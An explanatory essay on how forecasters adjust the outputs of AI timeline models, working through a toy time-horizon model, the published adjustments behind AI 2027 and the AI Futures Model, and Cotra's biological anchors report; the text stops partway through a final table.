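# Judgmental adjustments to the outputs of AI timeline models

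## What a timeline model outputs and where judgment enters

An AI timeline model outputs a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some milestone, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Some of these models compare the computation used to train AI with the computation in a human brain. Others extend a trend in what AI systems can do until it reaches a level that the author thinks is sufficient for the milestone.

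The people who build the models seldom adopt the output unchanged. They adjust it, usually to a later date, for things they know the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data, a war, a new law or a mistake in their own code. The unadjusted output is called the within-model forecast, and the author's final estimate is the all-things-considered forecast. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives both, and each author's all-things-considered date is one to three years later than the within-model date. The paper is a technical supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the leading company in 2027.

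### From a trend and a threshold to a spread of dates

A small invented model shows the mechanism. Suppose that AI can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, that this length doubles every four months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once the length reaches 2,048 hours, about one working year. The waiting time is then

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required length ÷ present length).

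Going from 16 hours to 2,048 takes seven doublings, and seven times four is 28 months.

The model gives a single date when its inputs are fixed and a distribution of dates when they are uncertain. Suppose the doubling time could be three, four or six months, and the required length could be 512, 2,048 or 8,192 hours (five, seven or nine doublings), with the three values of each input equally likely. The nine combinations give waits of 15, 20, 21, 27, 28, 30, 36, 42 and 54 months, each with a one in nine chance. The median is 28 months. The milestone has a one in three chance of arriving within two years and a one in nine chance of taking more than four.

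Working models do the same thing with continuous ranges and many random draws. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses a model with eight parameters, and Kwa calls the assumptions behind their values "basically educated guesses". So a within-model forecast already contains a good deal of judgment. Some of it is in the equations. The invented model assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but if each took 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings would need 21 months instead of 28. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure which shape was right, so they assigned probabilities to both. Lifland gave 45% to a trend that speeds up in this way, and Jurkovic gave 40%.

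### Time horizon, effective compute and two milestones

The task length in the example stands for a real measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the task duration, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed with a stated reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and compared those times with the models' success rates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

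The reliability level in the definition matters a lot. In METR's early data, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the horizon to about a fifth. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so in the invented model the stricter standard would delay the milestone by nine months. The measurements are also rough. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

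Forecasters also have to use judgment to set the required horizon, since they can't read it off a graph. For the milestone in AI 2027, Lifland's median requirement was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. They worked from the same data, but their medians are more than six doublings apart, a difference of about two years in the invented model.

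Extending a trend along the calendar also assumes that companies will keep adding computing power and improving their algorithms as fast as before. Many models drop that assumption by forecasting effective compute over time and then predicting capability from it. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as the physical computation that a given level of performance would have required without the algorithmic progress. If a company uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need only a third of the computation to get the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

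When a model includes effective compute, a slowdown in chip purchases can slow the progress it forecasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theory in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would double the time horizon's doubling time. A weakness of effective compute is that someone has to decide which systems count as equally capable before estimating how much computation an algorithm saves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the concept in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they increasingly doubt that one number for training compute can determine capability.

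Two milestones recur in this literature. AI 2027 uses the superhuman coder (SC). Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company has an SC when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The definition includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later introduced the automated coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

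AC is a somewhat lower bar than SC, so a forecaster who switches from quoting SC dates to quoting AC dates will seem to expect faster progress even if their views haven't changed. METR's simpler model predicts a different event, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, and its median of 2032 applies only to that event.

### Ways to move the result

Suppose the person who built the invented model distrusts the nine dates. The table shows how each of five responses changes the forecast.

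| What the author does | Median wait | Chance within 18 months | Chance of more than 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 28 months | 11% | 11% |
| Shades an input: every doubling time one month longer | 35 months | 0% | 22% |
| Adds a catch-all allowance of six months | 34 months | 0% | 11% |
| Moves the output: every date twelve months later | 40 months | 0% | 22% |
| Widens the output: every date twice as far from the median | 28 months | 33% | 22% |
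| Averages equally with a second model whose waits are all twice as long | 41 months | 6% | 39% |

Input shading means entering a value other than the one the cited data suggest. A modeller who suspects that the test tasks overstate the AI's ability might enter doubling times of four, five and seven months where the data suggest three, four and six. The extra month applies to every doubling, so the delay is five months if AI needs five doublings and nine months if it needs nine. A reader who sees only the entered value cannot tell how much of it is measurement and how much is caution. But the value is a claim about a measurable quantity, so next year's measurements will help show whether it was right. A modeller can also adjust the equations instead of the numbers. METR's simpler model contains three assumptions that Kwa describes as deliberately conservative, including that automation approaches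 but never reaches 100% of research work.

A catch-all allowance is time or probability set aside inside the model for obstacles that nobody has named. Lifland and Jurkovic include one for "other task difficulty gaps", which they explain as "unknown unknowns". In the invented model, adding six months inside the model has the same effect as adding them to its finished output, because the model doesn't rescale the allowance. The two differ in Lifland and Jurkovic's model because they count the allowance in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and their simulated AI speeds up research along the way. If research runs at twice the 2024 pace, a six-month allowance takes three months of calendar time.

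An output adjustment changes the model's final distribution without changing the model itself. People often report one as a single number ("I add a year"), which doesn't specify how the distribution changes. Moving every date twelve months later puts the earliest at 27 months. Someone who meant only that something unforeseen would probably cause delay has then also ruled out the milestone arriving in the next two years, a strong claim that their reason for the adjustment does not support.

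An author who instead widens the distribution, by doubling each date's distance from the median, thinks the model is less reliable than it looks but has no view about the direction of its error. The median stays the same, but the chance of arrival within eighteen months triples. Someone worried about being unprepared should be more concerned after this change and less concerned after a twelve-month shift, even though both authors would say that they had "adjusted for model uncertainty".

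The author can also stretch only the dates later than the median, which leaves the median at 28 months but raises the average wait from 30 months to 36. A reader given only medians would not see the adjustment.

Averaging brings in a second forecast and gives each a weight. The second forecast may come from another model. Lifland and colleagues combine three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on AI company revenue. The second forecast may also be the author's own intuition, which nobody else can inspect. In both cases the weights are a matter of judgment. When Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of the early 2020s, its staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, and the weighted average had a median of 2089. A weighted average of surveys, forecasting platforms and individual opinions had a median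 of 2045. Epoch warned that the combined dates, especially those from the models, were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging. People's forecasts in that review were decades earlier than the models' forecasts, so judgment does not always push dates later.

### Which event the forecast is about

Whether an adjustment makes sense depends on whether the forecast is unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast gives the date the milestone will actually arrive, allowing for wars, export bans and recessions, while a conditional forecast gives the date it would arrive if certain events did not happen. Take the one in three chance of arrival within two years, and suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance that a war or a law stops the work for both years. The unconditional probability is then 80% of one third, or about 27%, while the probability conditional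 on no such interruption is still 33%. Lowering the conditional probability to account for war would be a mistake, because it already assumes that no war stops the work.

Lifland and Jurkovic may have adjusted their forecast for events they had already assumed would not happen. They began by assuming no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. They then took account of geopolitics and macroeconomics in their all-things-considered forecast. Some of this may be consistent, since a recession could slow investment without violating those assumptions. But they do not say which part of geopolitics was left to adjust for.

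In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues conceded that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to make future forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Their November forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, that condition is looser, because it allows for unintended slowdowns, such as one caused by a war that happened to destroy chip factories.

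A forecast can also be conditional on avoiding technical obstacles. Kwa expects every reasonable timeline model to predict that AI will overtake human AI researchers by the end of 2035, provided that progress does not hit "a wall" and nobody slows it on purpose. Kwa describes a wall as something like growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architecture and nothing else useful to spend resources on. A catch-all allowance is meant to cover obstacles like these, so a forecast that assumes they won't occur no longer needs the allowance.

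Publishing a conditional forecast is reasonable, but anyone using it to plan for the actual world has to estimate the probability of a slowdown themselves. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If a government halts the largest training runs in 2028 and the milestone has not arrived by 2030, a conditional forecast of 2029 has not been proved wrong, because its condition did not hold.

### What could show an adjustment to be wrong

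Every row of the table is easy to produce. The author of the invented model could have added three months or thirty, and either would have seemed prudent. It is harder to distinguish an adjustment that evidence could correct from one that can be any size the author likes, including the size that returns the result to the date the author had in mind before building the model.

Forecasters and their critics have proposed three checks on these adjustments. One is the base rate, meaning how often something happened in a defined set of comparable past cases. An author who adds a year for unforeseen obstacles could look at how late earlier technical projects of similar length ran. Another is sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. In the invented model, the median rises from 21 months to 42 between the shortest and longest doubling times,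 and from 20 to 36 between the lowest and highest required horizons, so the author can at least compare a proposed twelve-month adjustment with the uncertainty already in the model. The third is the track record, meaning whether a forecaster's past adjustments brought the forecasts closer to what happened than the unadjusted models had been.

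## Adjustments published with AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The forecasts behind AI 2027 and its successor, the AI Futures Model, are the best-documented case of output adjustment, because the forecasters published both their models' outputs and their own views in April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the adjustments by date. TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is the group's term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

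| When and who | Forecast | Model | Adjusted | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Lifland | SC, median | December 2028 | 2030 | About 18 months later | Possible flaws and omissions in the model; other methods gave later dates |
| April 2025, Jurkovic | SC, median | 2027 | 2028 | About a year later | Factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics |
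| April 2025, FutureSearch | SC, median | January 2032 | November 2033 | 22 months later | Government intervention, geopolitical trouble, company stumbles, other company priorities |
| December 2025, Lifland | AC, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 18 months later | Unknown model errors; data bottlenecks |
| December 2025, Lifland | AC, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later | None given separately |
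| December 2025, Kokotajlo | AC, median | 2029 | 2030 | One year later | Caution, after weighing considerations on both sides |
| January 2026, Lifland | TED-AI, median | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | About 18 months earlier | The model omits automation of hardware work and of the wider economy |
| August 2026, Halstead | AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 10 points lower | Model too confident; unknown unknowns |
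| August 2026, Halstead | AC by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | Almost 10 points lower | The same |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | AC, median | The model's date | A month before it | One month earlier | Progress at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027 |

### April 2025: one structure, three sets of numbers

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in time horizons. Lifland trusted the other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, considerably more. It estimated when an AI would roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the actual job: longer tasks, bigger codebases, no automatic scoring, several projects at once, knowledge specific to a leading AI company, and the required cost and speed. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company,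 made their own estimates using the same structure.

Lifland's version of the model had a median of December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. If 2030 means mid-2030, the adjustment added about 18 months, or 40%, to the model's waiting time. In April the paper described the adjusted forecasts only as including other possible influences, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Lifland explained the adjustment more fully nine months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some of it allowed for the chance that the model was muddled, had a poor framework or left things out. The rest came from other heuristics and models, which on the whole pointed to later dates.

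A forecaster who distrusts the framework has reason mainly to widen the distribution, while one who also trusts other methods has reason to average their results with the model's. Lifland reported only the total adjustment, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

The adjustment can also be seen as the result of Lifland only partly updating an earlier forecast. In mid-2024 Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group equates with TED-AI, was 2035. It fell to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and to 2031 when AI 2027 came out. On this reading, the adjustment is the gap that remained between Lifland's forecast and the model's after these updates. A partial update can be reasonable, since someone with good reasons for expecting 2035 shouldn't drop them all because a new model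 gives a different date. But the right size for the adjustment then depends on how good the old reasons were, and Lifland no longer remembers exactly what led to the 2035 forecast, beyond having spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

Jurkovic moved the median from 2027 to 2028 and gave no reason beyond the shared description. The adjustment also narrowed the benchmarks-and-gaps model's 80% interval from 2025–2044 to 2026–2040, making very late arrival less likely. Averaging with the time-horizon model, whose interval ended in 2033, could have this effect, but a general allowance for unforeseen problems would not.

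Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, published the group's exact dates before and after its adjustment, along with its reasons for the change. Governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading company might suffer a setback such as losing a lawsuit, or companies might not make superhuman coding their top priority. Schwarz put the resulting delay at about a year, but the two dates are 22 months apart. The smaller figure may come from the rounded years in the published table, 2032 and 2033. This is the most specific explanation of any April adjustment, but Schwarz gave no probability for any of these possibilities, so a reader who thinks an invasion is half as likely as FutureSearch did cannot work out how many months to subtract.

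Disagreements about inputs moved the forecasts more than these adjustments did. FutureSearch's model median was three years later than Lifland's. Schwarz compared FutureSearch's estimates with AI 2027's and found that FutureSearch allowed 14 more months for working without automatic feedback, 8 more for large codebases, 7 more for cost and speed, and 10 more for obstacles that nobody had named.

### The allowance for unnamed gaps

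This catch-all allowance is the last item in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Its median, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, was 5.5 for Lifland, 3 for Jurkovic and 14.7 for FutureSearch. As a rough measure of its importance, it makes up 13% of the sum of Lifland's median gaps, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

The medians understate the allowance because the distribution is lognormal, with a long tail of high values. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 1 to 30 months, and his mean is about 13 months. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, so a simulated run that draws an unusually long delay for large codebases or missing feedback tends to draw a long delay for the unnamed obstacles too. This is a sensible way to represent the possibility that the forecasters underestimated all the delays at once.

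Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic explained the size of the allowance. For FutureSearch's 14.7 months, the paper repeats word for word the four reasons given for FutureSearch's estimate for missing feedback, which looks like a copying mistake. Elsewhere, Schwarz named communication between AI agents as a leading candidate. Even when humans choose the project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to combine their work.

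The model includes other cautious adjustments. From price trends, Lifland estimated that AI would need between 0.35 and 1.5 years to become cheap and fast enough. Lifland raised and widened this range to between 0.2 and 3 years because of a complication about speed, and then widened it to between 0.1 and 4 years "for good measure". The median is the geometric mean of the two ends, so the last step, though meant as caution, lowered it from about 0.77 years to 0.63. The model also halves the growth rate of computing power from 2029, on the grounds that investment can't keep rising so fast, and slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028.

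FutureSearch's output adjustment mostly avoided counting the same obstacles twice. Its allowance was chiefly for technical difficulties, such as coordination between agents, while its output adjustment was for governments, wars and corporate trouble. Either kind of obstacle could occur without the other.

Lifland's two allowances overlap. He justified the one inside the model entirely by "unknown unknowns" and the one outside it partly by missing factors. Both would cover an ability that the job requires but nobody thought to list. Only the output adjustment would cover a wrong assumption about how much AI speeds up research, because adding another difficulty to the model doesn't correct a faulty equation.

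The overlap cannot explain most of the shift in Lifland's median. Removing the allowance would bring the median forward by about half a year, or less if AI were already speeding up research by then, whereas the output adjustment was 18 months. Double counting could matter more for the late dates, since the top of the allowance's interval is 30 months. The mention of macroeconomics raises the same problem, because a model that halves the growth of computing power in 2029 already includes some of the effect of a weak economy. Jurkovic said too little for anyone to check for double counting. The forecasters could have avoided counting the allowance twice by setting it to zero, rerunning the model and adjusting that output, so that a single number covered all their caution about unnamed obstacles.

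An allowance for mistakes should also change when somebody finds mistakes. By May 2025, corrections to the model had moved Lifland's median 15 months later, to March 2030, almost as late as the adjusted forecast. If the April adjustment stood for undiscovered errors, these discoveries should have reduced it, and the adjusted forecast should have moved less than the model did. Instead, Lifland's AGI median moved two years that July, from 2031 to 2033, partly because of new evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Finding several mistakes also suggests that more remain, which is a fair argument for increasing the allowance again. But a forecaster who increases it after every discovery should state how many more mistakes they expect, because otherwise the allowance has no limit.

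### December 2025: coding later, takeoff faster

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The model relates time horizons to effective compute and also covers takeoff, the period from the automated coder (AC) to superintelligence. With Lifland's parameters, it gave an AC median of late 2030, while Lifland's own median was mid-2032.

Lifland's first main reason was unknown limitations and mistakes in the model. The group had tested this model more thoroughly than the last one, so Lifland wanted a smaller allowance for them than in April. The total shift was still about 18 months, as in April, but it fell from about 40% to about 30% of the waiting time the model had given. The 18 months also covered the second reason, data, so it is impossible to tell how much the allowance for mistakes shrank. Lifland defended making such an allowance by pointing to the April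 adjustment, which now looked closer to right than the April model's own date, though neither date had arrived yet.

The reason about data is easier to examine than the one about unknown mistakes, which nobody can write an equation for. The model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland accepted that data could constrain progress more or less than this, and guessed that modelling it would add a little time, at least if AI companies could not rely fully on data generated by AI. Somebody could write an equation for the effect of data and compare the result with Lifland's guess.

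Lifland made the largest change at the late end of the distribution, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The 10th percentile was mid-2027. Saying only that Lifland "added a year and a half" leaves out the larger shift, which reflects a belief that if AI has not automated coding by the middle of the century, it might still not have done so decades later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, was at first unsure whether to forecast earlier or later dates than the model. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that AC was at most five years away, and some private information also pointed to earlier dates. But Kokotajlo worried about relying so heavily on one trend. The trend had recently become steeper, but Kokotajlo suspected that this came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, and that companies would soon be unable to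 keep expanding it at the same pace. Kokotajlo also considered the model's results when the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate instead of an accelerating one. AC then arrived five years later, in 2034, or in 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months as it recently had.

Kokotajlo next moved every date one year later, which put the AC median in 2030, and then widened the distribution in both directions. The result included a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. The delay lowered the chance of very early arrival, and the widening partly offset that reduction.

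Kokotajlo's adjustment is some evidence against the suspicion that forecasters always adjust a model's output back towards what they believed before. His intuition was still that roughly the events of AI 2027 would happen, only a year or two slower. The model gave later dates, and he mostly deferred to it. He then adjusted the forecast a year later still, which moved it further from his intuition.

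Kokotajlo's handling of the private information is harder to defend. He planned to revisit the forecast within one to three months, when more information would be available, and already expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to move a forecast in one direction should make part of that change immediately, because a probability should equal the average of the values the forecaster expects it to take later.

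Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster, though they had adjusted its coding forecast to be later. Lifland raised the chance of going from AC to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model includes AI speeding up software research but leaves out AI that designs and manufactures hardware or automates the rest of the economy. These would take longer to have an effect, so they matter more to the three-year figure. Lifland thought that unknown mistakes were a reason to expect a slower takeoff, just as they were a reason to expect later coding, but judged that the missing automation outweighed them. Kokotajlo moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones and said he "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution.

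Lifland's adjustments to takeoff were large enough that the forecast went from later than the model's at AC to earlier at TED-AI. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's AC median was about a year and a half later than the model's, while Lifland's TED-AI median, January 2035, was about a year and a half earlier. This shortened the gap between the two medians from about five and a half years to two and a half. The opposite directions are consistent because each has its own reason. Applying a general rule of adding a year or two to the model's dates would therefore miss Lifland's TED-AI date by about three years.

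The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons it gave were mostly changes to inputs. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the faster recent trend, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

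Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for AC from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the new doubling time if the trend is steady. This change is a third of the size of Lifland's output adjustment and rests on an impression, but it appears to readers as a parameter. Comparing only the models' outputs with the adjusted forecasts therefore misses some of the judgment that went into these dates.

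### August 2026: three forecasters adjust one model

The August update gave adjustments by Lifland, Kokotajlo and, for the first time, Brendan Halstead, another author at the AI Futures Project. All three used the same model with their own parameters, and each adjusted its output differently.

Lifland again adjusted his AC forecast to be later, giving the same two reasons as in December in nearly the same words. Eight months on, the model still did not include the data bottleneck. The group had added another missing factor, the time needed to retrain an AI before algorithmic improvements take effect, which made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower. This shows how modellers can replace an adjustment that has a specific reason with an equation, so that the forecaster no longer needs to make it.

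Halstead adjusted probabilities instead of dates. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. About 20% falls between the two dates both before and after the change, so the adjustment in effect moved ten percentage points from before January 2030 to after January 2035. A one-year delay would instead have moved probability from before 2030 into 2030 itself.

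Giving the model a weight of 87% and assuming for the other 13% that AC arrives after 2035 produces nearly the same numbers (61% and 78%). This restates the adjustment as a claim people can debate, that there is roughly a one in eight chance that something missing from the model will keep AC from arriving for more than eight years.

Halstead's reasons do not obviously lead to that number. Two were reasons to expect earlier dates. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead also expected more investment in AI infrastructure than the model's inputs from December allowed for. As a reason to expect later dates, Halstead worried that the AIs' "epistemics and alignment", roughly how well they reason and whether they do what people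 intend, might improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck. The last reason was unknown unknowns.

Halstead wrote explicit rules for adjusting takeoff length, the time between AC and TED-AI, and applied them to each simulated run. One rule caps the takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, to account for the automation of hardware research. A seven-year takeoff therefore has a 25% chance of becoming two years, a 25% chance of becoming five and a 50% chance of staying at seven. The other rule applies to a run with 25% probability and sets a minimum of six months, to account for sequential steps that the model omits.

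Because Halstead stated the rules, readers can check them against the reasons. Halstead wrote that accounting for faster hardware production would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". The rules only halve the probability of such takeoffs, because half the time the maximum is ten years or there is no maximum. If the model gave these takeoffs 40%, they would still have 20% after the adjustment, so either the rules are too weak or the stated reason is too strong.

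Kokotajlo, who had added a year in December, now moved the model's AC date one month earlier. He based this on a comparison of real events with the AI 2027 scenario, which takes 1.75 years to get from spring 2025 to automated coding at the start of 2027. Events appeared to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the same progress would take 2.3 years (1.75 / 0.75), putting automated coding in mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's speed, the date would be early 2028.

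Kokotajlo was also slightly more confident than the model, because its three ways of estimating AC had given nearly the same date. The agreement has some value, since Kokotajlo chose the inputs without calculating what they would produce. But the three methods differ mainly in how they set the capability level needed for AC. They share the model's assumptions about computing power, staff and the effect of AI on research, so an error in those would move all three dates together. The authors also said they might have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo knew of no other consideration strong enough to change the date much, and did not explain why caution had led to a one-year adjustment in December but none in August.

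Adjusting each milestone by hand can also make forecasts contradict one another. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted median was December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research, but November 2028 for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. TED-AI should already be able to do AI research, so its median should not be earlier. A one-month error doesn't matter in practice, but the same procedure could produce larger ones. Halstead's rules can't put TED-AI before AC, because they adjust the time between the two milestones within each run.

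### Whether the adjusted dates allowed for slowdowns

The August decision to assume the fastest technically feasible pace also affects how to read the earlier adjustments. The AI Futures Project admitted that, until then, the authors "hadn't thought much about" whether their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, regardless of what the supplementary materials had implied.

FutureSearch was not part of this decision, but the same condition would greatly change its April 2025 forecast. It had added 22 months to the model's date, mostly for non-technical reasons. If it had assumed the fastest feasible pace, nearly all of that delay would disappear and its forecast would return to about January 2032. The model's date is therefore better than the adjusted one for comparing FutureSearch with the August forecasts.

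The new condition probably makes little difference to Lifland's December median, because model errors and data bottlenecks are both technical reasons. The 90th percentile of 2085 is more ambiguous, because a delay of many decades could come from a missing scientific breakthrough or a lasting international ban, and Lifland did not say which the figure included. Kokotajlo's 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 has the same ambiguity. A planner who relied on the supplementary materials may have wrongly believed that the date they used allowed for regulation.

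This also affects comparisons over time. A forecaster who in December gave a 50% chance of AC by some date, allowing a 15% chance that government action would prevent it until then, would give 50 ÷ 85, or 59%, under the August condition. The forecast would rise by nine points, nearly as much as Halstead's whole adjustment, with no change in the forecaster's beliefs. The group did not say which authors had assumed what, so nobody can remove this effect from the published changes between December and August.

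Under the new condition, Halstead's worry about alignment is a borderline case. If engineers cannot make an AI reliable enough to work without human programmers, the limit is technical and belongs in the forecast. But the forecast assumes that the company will not choose to spend another year testing an AI that is already reliable enough.

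## A discount inside a model: algorithmic progress in the biological anchors report

The AI Futures forecasters published their own dates next to their models' dates, so readers can calculate the difference. That difference is almost zero for the best-known earlier timeline model, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), because Cotra put her caution into the inputs. The report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and its median was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model's probabilities had been "roughly close" to her all-things-considered view.

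One of those inputs was how fast better algorithms reduce the computation an AI needs. Cotra described both the data she had found and the cautious adjustment she made to them, and newer measurements now make it possible to check that adjustment. John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025) compared a successor of her model with those measurements. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) extended the comparison to Cotra's own model.

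### Computation needed and computation affordable

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra split the question in two. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and how likely it was that anyone could afford that much in a given year. Her formula for the first was

training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) that the AI performs per second of its own experience. Cotra's central value was 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change in the AI's behaviour helped. K·P^α is the number of such stretches of experience the AI must learn from, which rises with the number of adjustable parameters, P. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.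 The median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on whether H was closer to a second or to several years.

Three of her hypotheses used short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on other biological quantities: the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up (the lifetime anchor), the number of bytes in the human genome, used as the AI's approximate number of parameters (the genome anchor), and all the computation animals' brains performed over the course of evolution (the evolution anchor). She spread 90% of her probability over the six and kept 10% as a catch-all allowance for the possibility that all of them were too low. She also lowered the probability of the smallest requirements within each hypothesis.

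Affordability depended on algorithms, the price of computation and willingness to spend. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Cotra assumed a billion-dollar training run in 2025, with spending doubling every two years until 2040 and then growing more slowly towards a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability for a given year was the share of the requirement distribution that somebody could afford by then. It was about 46% for 2050 and passed 50% in 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described affordability as a proxy, since the AI could arrive before or after somebody could afford to train it.

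Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". Kokotajlo replied that anyone who disagreed should change the inputs instead of averaging the result with some other method. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a larger requirement and have it fall at the rate that data collection improves. Only what the model still left out would then need an adjustment at the end. Algorithmic progress shows how this approach can go wrong.

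### Shading the halving time

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet had, so the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the time commercial software took to solve mixed integer programs (linear programs in which some quantities must be whole numbers) on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

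In the model, Cotra used halving times of between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. These imply that algorithms become between 1.22 and 1.41 times as efficient each year. The classifier data imply 1.68 times and the programming data 1.9 times.

She gave two reasons, which Alexander reprints. First, the data came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could directly optimise the training of a transformative model that did not yet exist. Second, halving the cost of such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Neither reason implies a particular number, and Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the estimate and that some readers would prefer to adjust it in the other direction. She had also spent less time on algorithmic progress than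 on any other main component of the model.

The shading was less arbitrary than the 16-month figure alone suggests, because Cotra had a second, older source, a 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in six fields. She did not examine it in detail, but her adviser Paul Christiano summarised it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Most of her values lie towards the slow end of that range. But Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and for some systems trained by reinforcement learning. This finding gave forecasters who expected transformative AI to come from those methods a reason to shade towards faster progress.

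### The ceiling on future gains

Cotra also limited how much algorithms could ever improve from their 2020 level, another cautious assumption that has received less attention than the halving time. The table gives the limit for each hypothesis and the year algorithms would reach it if they improved at a constant rate from 2020. The last column uses the rate of about 3x a year that Epoch AI later estimated.

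| Hypothesis (weight) | Cotra's halving time | Limit on total gain | Limit reached at Cotra's rate | At the 16-month rate | At 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor (5%) | 3.5 years | 100x | 2043 | 2029 | 2024 |
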